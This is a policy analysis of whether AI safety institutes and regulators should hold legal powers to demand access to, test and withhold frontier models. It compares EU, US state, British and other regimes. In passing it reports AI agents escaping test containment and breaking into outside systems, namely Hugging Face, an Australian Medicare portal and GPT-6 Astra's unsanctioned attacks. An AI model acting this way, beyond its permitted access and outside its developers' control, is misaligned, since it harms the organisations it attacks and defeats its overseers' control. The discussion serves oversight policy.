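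A fine of that size can make refusing a test more expensive than submitting to one, even for a developer with a risky model. In the earlier invented example, a developer refused because it would lose $14 million by submitting a model with a 30% chance of a bad finding. If this developer has a turnover of $20 billion, its maximum fine is $600 million. Even a 3% chance of paying that fine costs $18 million on average, which is more than it would lose by submitting.

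Fines take time, though, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence in the file, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In emergencies, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears, on the evidence so far, to have broken the Act. The Commission could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

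A provider might also challenge an interim order in court. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission cannot use detailed rules to give itself a power the Act does not contain.

### Why this is not a licence

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model in the EU. Under Article 92, the office "may" evaluate models but has no duty to, and companies do not have to delay a launch to give it time for testing.

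Belfield describes one possible system of real licensing, called release gate regulation. Independent testers would examine each high-risk model, and a regulator would use their results to decide whether to authorise its release. If the results did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards. He also considers requiring approval before a large training run begins, as regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

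A licensing system and the EU procedure differ most when the regulator is slow. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch, and the regulator needs 60 days to test it. Under a licensing system, the launch moves back by a month. Under the EU procedure, the model launches on schedule unless the Commission has grounds for an interim order, and the test results arrive a month later.

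The EU comes closest to requiring testing before release in its code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, though they usually choose those outsiders themselves. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be, and published the European Commission's report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

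### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right because his company represents AI providers in the EU.

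One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how the developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies received some of the August requests.

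The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU law, a company can usually leave a simple request unanswered, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq explains that this rule applies to the office's questions about certain AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests separately, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. A provider that ignored one of these letters about its model would therefore risk a fine.

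A second round followed the break-ins by AI agents. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked both companies about every instance in which a model broke out of containment, whether any of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

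This episode is the clearest example of what a legal power adds. The AI Office could reject the first set of documents and attach a possible fine to its next request, whereas an institute without legal powers would have had to accept them. The Commission has not published the replies to that request, so the public does not know whether they were any better.

In an explanation of its new powers, the European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers when talks are not enough. The talks began in August 2025, when the duties on providers took effect, and the Commission considers that they changed little in August 2026.

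In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December it had not announced any evaluation of a specific model, fine or order under the new powers. The UK institute, which cannot compel anyone, had tested more than 30 models by April.

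Part of the explanation is that the powers are new, and staffing may be another part. The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, and only one of its original five units dealt with AI safety. Araujo and colleagues put the AI Office's setup funding at €46.5 million in total, less than the UK institute now receives each year. More recent figures for the safety unit would be more useful than either of these, but the Commission's autumn announcements did not include them.

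The office has added some capacity. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can call on the scientific panel, whose members took up their posts in June. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These businesses often notice faults early, and their complaints take few of the office's resources to handle.

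### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic raised the question of whether the Act applies to an agent that escapes from an internal test. The answer could decide how useful the EU's powers are. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it therefore does not apply to such an agent, Constantin reports.

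In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission can point out that the Act already places one duty on providers before release, since they must notify the Commission of powerful models they are still developing. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which are the conditions in which an agent breaks into another company's computers. But the Act's definition of such testing is written for planned trials, and these break-ins were unplanned. The Commission would have a much easier case if an escaped agent ran on a model that its developer was already selling in Europe.

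Even if the official's reading is correct, the Commission could investigate after an escape but could not inspect an internal test to prevent one. Until something went wrong, the EU would have little power over models that companies use only internally.

### What American states require

Several American states now regulate frontier developers, but none of the three main laws gives a government body the right to test a model.

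California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model on release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. In the EU, it is disputed whether the rules cover internal use.

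Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian Medicare portal without hurting anyone, so the company might not have had to report the incident even in California.

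New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The legislature originally passed a stronger version that banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a kind of power to stop releases, though a court would have had to apply it without a government test to rely on. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

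Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. The White House accord also promises outside auditors, but a company that breaks a state law faces legal consequences. Such audits typically check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which is useful but different from attacking the model to see how it responds.

These states have an advantage over the EU because several of the companies have their headquarters in California and all of them want to do business in New York. But the states' penalties are much smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million. The state laws also may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

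### Eleven jurisdictions compared

The table covers the body that each jurisdiction treats as its AI safety institute or the nearest equivalent. Each entry also lists any relevant power held by another part of government.

| Jurisdiction | Host body | Legal basis | Access power | Stop power | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | AI Act | Yes | Yes | Supervising providers |
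| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Government decision | No | No | Testing frontier models |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Government decision | No | No, but the department controls exports | National security tests and voluntary standards |
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | No, law planned | No, law planned | Monitoring, joint tests and advice |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | No | No | Guidance on testing |
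| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | No, but the science ministry has some | No, but the ministry can order a violation to stop | Research and evaluation methods |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | No | No | Research and joint tests |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Government decision | No | No | Research |
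| India | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | No | No | Research through universities |
| France | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision | No, EU powers apply | No, EU powers apply | Coordinating state evaluators |
| China | Network of research organisations | None | No, but the internet regulator has some | No, but the regulator can suspend services | Research and foreign exchanges |

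Only the EU's body has both powers. Canada gave its institute C$50 million but no authority over developers, so funding does not explain the difference.

A 2022 Canadian bill would have let a minister order an audit of a high-impact AI system, or order a company to stop using one that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, two months after Canada's AI safety institute opened.

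A national institute can do without legal powers if another body has them, as in France. The EU's AI Office already oversees French developers such as Mistral, so the French institute, which brings together the state's existing cyber and testing experts, can concentrate on technical work.

#### South Korea: a statute without powers

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gave it a basis in law, which the British and American bodies still lack. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute that analyses risks, develops evaluation methods and works with other countries, but it does not give the institute power to demand anything from a developer.

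Article 40 of the Act lets the science ministry demand materials, send officials into a company's offices, and order the company to stop or correct a violation. But the ministry needs a suspected violation or a complaint before it can act, whereas the AI Office can inspect a model just because it is new and unusually capable.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A developer that expected to lose $14 million by submitting a risky model would rather pay $20,000 than submit it. A statute can therefore make an institute permanent without making developers cooperate. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but sets no penalties.

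#### China: compulsory checks on a different problem

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since 2023, a company has had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the authorities, before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can demand information and order a service to stop.

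The technical standard for these assessments requires the company to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable for it to pass. Most of the questions test the content of the answers, such as whether they undermine the political system, discriminate against a group or infringe someone's rights.

These checks don't seem to have done much about cyber misuse, the danger that most worries the British and American testers. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, for example, both had weak safeguards against it. The registration rules apply to services for the public in China, so a company can publish a model's weights for the rest of the world without putting them through the same process. A government that makes testing compulsory still has to choose the right tests and apply them to the right product.

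China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no part in this. It is a network of research organisations formed in early 2025, and it has no power over developers either. Araujo and colleagues observed that an earlier Chinese network had only weak links to the government.

### Setting the terms of a test

A legal power lets the government decide how a test takes place. When Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms with outside evaluators in October, one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, Reuters reported. Some experts told Reuters that without legislation the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their models. The Commission can instead limit what a provider sees of a test by making it turn off its logs.

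Legal powers also determine who judges the evidence. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee how they would respond to a warning from the UK institute or the intelligence services. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could pause a model's training or release, or abandon the release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. Under that promise, Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing, whereas under Article 93 the Commission decides and the provider has to challenge the decision in court.

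Both men added that they do not always control a model when another company hosts it. A power to stop a model has the same difficulty, because a provider can comply fully with a recall while copies keep running on other companies' servers.

### Staff and the security of weights

A legal power to access AI models is of little use to a body that cannot run difficult tests. To build its Zero Energy network, for example, the UK institute needed people who knew both how companies defend themselves and how AI agents behave. A regulator without such staff could obtain a model within a week and still learn less from it than the institute learns from models that companies share voluntarily.

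The Commission can hire outside experts, but its own rules require it to consider first whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against a real conflict of interest, and it does not automatically exclude evaluators that work with OpenAI or Anthropic. But the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the companies that make them, so the Commission may have to choose between an expert with recent experience and one with no ties to providers.

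If the Commission copies a model's weights into its own test environment, it also has to protect them from foreign intelligence services, which even the developers may be unable to do. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels, on which a company at level three can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In 2024 no AI company had reached that level.

The July rules allow the Commission to test on the provider's own computers with logging off, which would avoid moving the weights. Its testers would then have to trust that the provider had turned the logging off, which matters most for tests built on secret information. The US centre has an advantage here because it can call on agencies that already run classified computer systems, while the AI Office has no intelligence service of its own.

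### Foreign companies and foreign governments

Nearly all the companies that concern the AI Office are American or Chinese, so its power depends on their wish to sell in Europe. The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, far more than Britain. Leaving that market would be expensive, and the EU could collect a fine from the European assets of companies with offices and customers there.

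Companies can still avoid the Commission's powers by not releasing a model in the EU, though they lose some sales. In 2024 Meta decided not to release in the EU its models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Commission would also find it hard to demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first gave only to American organisations.

The US government could block access too, since an export control like the one in June would apply to European officials as well as British testers. If American and European law conflicted, the EU's bigger market would give it more bargaining power than Britain would have, but it would not resolve the conflict.

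Other institutes have noticed the same dependence. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said in July that the restrictions on Mythos had unsettled the leading institutes (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted Washington to share relevant information before it took similar steps again. South Korea's AI Basic Act could not require this, because it binds companies and not the American government.

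### Whether compulsion costs goodwill

Supporters of voluntary testing worry that legal powers would make developers less open. Engineers probably speak more freely in voluntary meetings, such as the UK institute's weekly ones with OpenAI, than they would to a regulator that can fine their employer.

Some evidence supports this worry. Mondaq's legal analysis advises providers to review their answers to the AI Office thoroughly before submitting them, because an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. This review should make the answers more accurate, but it will also make them slower and more guarded. A company's lawyers may remove a guess or a half-understood warning sign that a tester would have found useful.

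On the other hand, the first formal requests do not seem to have ended cooperation in Europe. In September, after sending those requests, the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about its new test environments. Four months is too short to judge, and relations could look quite different after the AI Office demands a model against a company's wishes or orders one off the market, neither of which it has done yet.

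## Whether the institute or a separate regulator should hold the powers

The EU gave one body, the AI Office, the power to demand access to a model, test it and order it off the market. Britain could split these jobs. Both the Tony Blair Institute and the House of Commons business committee want the AI Security Institute to concentrate on the science and leave enforcement to another body. They differ on how soon Britain needs a new regulator and how much power to give it.

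### Four ways to divide the work

Parliament could establish the institute in law without giving it any power over developers. Ministers would then need a new Act to abolish it. The institute would still have to ask developers for access to unreleased models, and they could still refuse. Its advice would not be binding, so there would be little to challenge in court.

Parliament could instead give the institute the power to demand access to a model and test it, with a penalty for developers that refuse. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. If it thought a demand went too far, it could seek judicial review. The judge would decide whether the institute had acted lawfully, but not whether its concerns about the model were justified.

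A separate regulator could hold both the access power and the stop power, and use the institute as its laboratory. If a developer appealed against a ban, the institute's scientists might have to defend their methods before a tribunal. A developer that lost sales because of a faulty test would probably get no compensation. For example, Parliament has protected the Financial Conduct Authority from most claims for damages unless it acts in bad faith.

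The law could instead make developers hire government-licensed private auditors. The auditors would test the systems, and a public body would supervise them and act on their reports. A developer could sue an auditor whose careless work cost it money, but victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to sue. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that an investor who had relied on a company's audited accounts could not sue the auditor.

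| Design | Who demands access | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who can be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory institute without powers | Nobody, the institute can only ask | Institute | Developer | Almost nobody, since refusal is lawful and advice does not bind |
| Institute with an access power | Institute | Institute | Developer | A developer that refuses, or the institute over its demands |
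| Separate regulator with the institute as its technical arm | Regulator | Institute | Developer, unless the regulator intervenes | A developer that disobeys, or the regulator over its orders |
| Licensed private auditors | Auditor, with the law behind it | Auditor | Developer, unless the supervising body intervenes | A developer that refuses an audit, or a careless auditor |

The PIP breast implant scandal shows how private auditing can fail. PIP, a French manufacturer, paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its quality controls, as European law allowed. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the certifier until French officials found out in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine products or make surprise visits. French judges later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, after years of litigation. A law on AI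 auditors would therefore need to specify in advance whom they must compensate, and require them to test the model as well as review the developer's paperwork.

### The case for an institute that only advises

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with academics, argues for an independent institute that does not regulate. It compares the AI Security Institute with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which companies respect for their technical skill. It argues that the institute would lose companies' trust and its productive relationship with the industry if it became a regulator.

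Developers probably confide more in an adviser than in a regulator that can fine them, as the legal advice on how to respond to the EU's AI Office suggests.

Giving the institute regulatory powers could also change how it does science. Besides reporting that a model is probably dangerous and explaining the doubts, it would have to decide whether the developer broke a rule. If any result might end up before a tribunal, testers may prefer established methods that are easy to defend to new ones that might uncover an unknown kind of failure.

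Recruitment is another reason to keep the powers out of the institute. The institute competes for staff with the companies it tests, and some of its researchers will want to work for those companies later. A regulator would have to restrict such moves to avoid conflicts of interest, as the European Commission does with its outside experts. Those restrictions could put off the people who know how to test a frontier model.

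The Tony Blair Institute does not defend a purely voluntary system, noting that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It wants the AI Security Institute to monitor and publicly report whether developers comply with any binding rules, and existing regulators to enforce them. It says ministers could impose penalties based on the AI Security Institute's evidence until those responsibilities are clear, but warns that this could make enforcement political.

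Its model for this split is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department but has no regulatory powers, because the Information Commissioner's Office holds them.

In September 2024 the paper judged that the cyber and biological risks from existing models were limited, and concluded that they did not justify restrictive rules. That premise is now weaker, because models have since completed the institute's hardest simulated attacks and agents have broken into real organisations. But the case for separating the tester from the enforcer does not depend on it. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, without necessarily endorsing all of it, and their companies would benefit from a tester that cannot punish them.

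### The case against

A developer can ignore a body that can only advise. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Outside testing matters most in those cases, because if the developer already agreed that a fault was serious, its own staff would probably have persuaded it to act.

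Dependence on developers' goodwill may also make an institute's advice less frank. An institute that embarrasses a developer will have to ask it for another model a few months later, so it might leave a finding out of its public report or word it so cautiously that readers miss it. Ministers also depend on this goodwill, which may be why they avoided criticising Anthropic over Mythos 5.1.

The institute's published work does not look especially soft on developers. For example, it reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, a finding that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI. But nobody outside the institute knows what it left out, so the published work cannot settle whether it is soft.

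A legal power to demand access to models would reduce this dependence, because the institute could be blunt and still get the next model. Defenders of the voluntary system therefore have to explain why that power would destroy developers' trust even if the institute had no power over releases. Developers have more to fear from a ban or a large fine than from tests they mostly agree to already.

### The American crash investigators

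The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can order companies to hand over records, go to court if they refuse, and take wreckage for testing. But it cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. It can only recommend changes to companies and to authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers.

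The board reports that recipients have accepted roughly 80% of its recommendations. That is a good record for a body that can't enforce anything, and it is evidence against the claim that developers or regulators would simply ignore an advisory institute. However, the board has help that the UK institute lacks. Airlines know that the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The law also requires the transportation secretary to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department, and to give reasons for any refusal.

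The 80% figure also counts a cheap change to a manual the same as an expensive redesign. In 1970, after a fatal crash in Connecticut, the board first called for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Railways resisted for decades because of the cost. Congress made the systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. People can keep dying for decades while an advisory body's correct recommendation goes unadopted, so a few refusals like this one may matter more than hundreds of acceptances.

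The board also combines compulsion with cooperation. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations, because their engineers understand the equipment best, but they must follow its rules. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to some information about a door panel that had blown off one of the company's aircraft, after Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists. American law also bars people from using the board's accident reports as evidence when they sue for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold their engineers' help.

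An AI law could protect confidences in a similar way. If a developer told the institute about a fault, the regulator would have to find its own evidence before imposing a fine. Australia's parliamentary committee has proposed a rule close to this for incident reports. The trust that the Tony Blair Institute wants to preserve may therefore depend less on whether the tester has powers than on how others are allowed to use the information it collects.

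The comparison with the NTSB works best for incidents that have already happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate and gave them six days on site. A body with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the records and stayed until it understood them. The comparison is weaker for tests before release, which have to be finished within weeks, while NTSB investigations often take a year or more. The NTSB also usually investigates accidents that everybody knows about, whereas an AI tester has to persuade a developer that something bad could happen.

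Congress originally placed the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation, but made it fully independent in 1974 because the board might have to criticise that department. The UK institute still sits inside the Cabinet Office, alongside the ministers who decide whether to regulate AI.

On balance, the NTSB's experience supports giving an institute the power to demand evidence and giving another body the power to act on it. It gives little support for an institute that has neither power and no regulator to act on its findings.

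### The British bill that never came

Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By September, according to press reports that the Tony Blair Institute cites, ministers were planning a bill to make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding. The bill would also turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year.

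The bill did not appear. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was still asking the government about the case for an AI bill in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress towards one under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, either.

The institute has moved closer to the centre of government rather than to arm's length. This has probably made it more influential, since the prime minister now quotes its advice to MPs, but it has also made the institute easier to control. The Tony Blair Institute had warned against repeating the history of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was supposed to become independent, never did, and became less effective as a result.

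In 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict less advanced systems that might lead to superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers backed calls for such a ban, according to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacked government support.

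### Two committees, two kinds of regulator

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. In September its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was mainly worried about how people use AI. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and employers that discipline workers because a system flagged them.

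The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks developers have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. It also criticises the lack of any power to test a system before release or block its release. But the Information Commissioner's Office said in its evidence that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

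*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, concentrates on frontier models. The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with a hearing at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. Four developers then answered questions about how they work with the institute, and the institute appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs agreed their report within four weeks.

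The committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It wants to divide the work between three bodies, as the Society for Computers & Law explains:

- Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament.
- The AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence.
- A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. It could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

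Developers of high-risk systems would have to give "independent evaluators" meaningful access, and have a system reassessed after a major change to its abilities, safeguards or use. So private firms might do much of the testing. The committee sees testing and checking AI as a potential British export industry, which gives the government a second motive for licensing such firms. The government should not let that motive influence its decisions about whether they are good enough.

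The power to pause training may be hard to use because, as the committee acknowledges, companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the obvious exception. The power to ban a release in Britain would affect many more companies.

The two committees' regulators would need quite different staff. One would investigate an unfair recruitment system, perhaps years after an employer started using it, while the other would have weeks to decide whether a model's hacking ability justifies delaying its launch. One body could do both, but rushed decisions about new models might easily displace its other work. Parliament could also set up a new regulator more quickly by giving it only frontier models and leaving discrimination and privacy to the regulators that already handle them.

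### Why ministers want to stay voluntary

The government's best argument is that voluntary testing has mostly worked. In August, Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique" and said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", ITPro reported. The White House has also dropped its request that developers hold back models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), though the White House could repeat the request.

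Ministers also worry that rules will go out of date. One told a UK parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the way AI is developing. That risk is a good reason not to write a computing threshold into an Act, but Parliament could still create the powers and leave the technical details to rules that officials can update, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends and the EU has done.

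Narayan's argument at the Labour Party conference was much weaker. He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the state does not forbid the training.

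The argument also does not apply to the models that Britain tests. American and Chinese companies mostly train them outside Britain, then offer them to British customers. Getty Images dropped part of its British copyright case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the company had trained its image model in Britain.

The government has also rejected critics' proposal for a "last resort" authority to switch off AI models acting on their own in an emergency. A government spokesman said that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. A British order would not stop a criminal abroad, but it could protect British businesses from a model that goes beyond its instructions while working for them. The spokesman's objection also does not apply to an access power, because testers can warn hospitals about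 a model even if the government cannot stop it.

### What developers say

The largest developers no longer oppose regulation in principle. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

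TechRadar points out that a company with billions of dollars can afford expensive compulsory tests more easily than a small competitor can. OpenAI would limit the rules to the biggest companies, which addresses much of this concern. A company can also support regulation in general without accepting a British regulator that could delay its products.

Developers also object, more specifically, that each additional government with access to a model could leak it or use it for espionage. Suppose each government that holds a copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1% with one government and about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) with 20. A developer might trust Britain and still worry that other governments would demand the same access once Britain had it.

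The Tony Blair Institute proposes that countries accept each other's tests, as some already do for medical devices. This would mean fewer copies and less work for developers. But Britain would then depend on another country to test well and share what it finds.

### The prime minister's four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He set out four guardrails for countries to agree on during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Humans should be able to see when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

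Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, had questioned him at the hearing. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles. The prime minister did not adopt the powers needed to carry them out. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It announces a cabinet committee on AI, but no new regulator or bill on frontier models.

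The statement promises money and a law on cyber security. The Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen the rules for essential services such as health and water, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. But these duties concern the organisations that might be attacked. The government describes no duty on an AI developer to report that its own agent has broken into someone's system.

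Government services are not yet covered either, and ministers have promised only to review whether they should be. If an agent broke into a British government website, as one did with Australia's Medicare portal, the bill as the government describes it might not require anyone to report the break-in.

The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so the reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. In it, ministers will have to say whether they accept a separate regulator, a question the prime minister did not settle in the statement.
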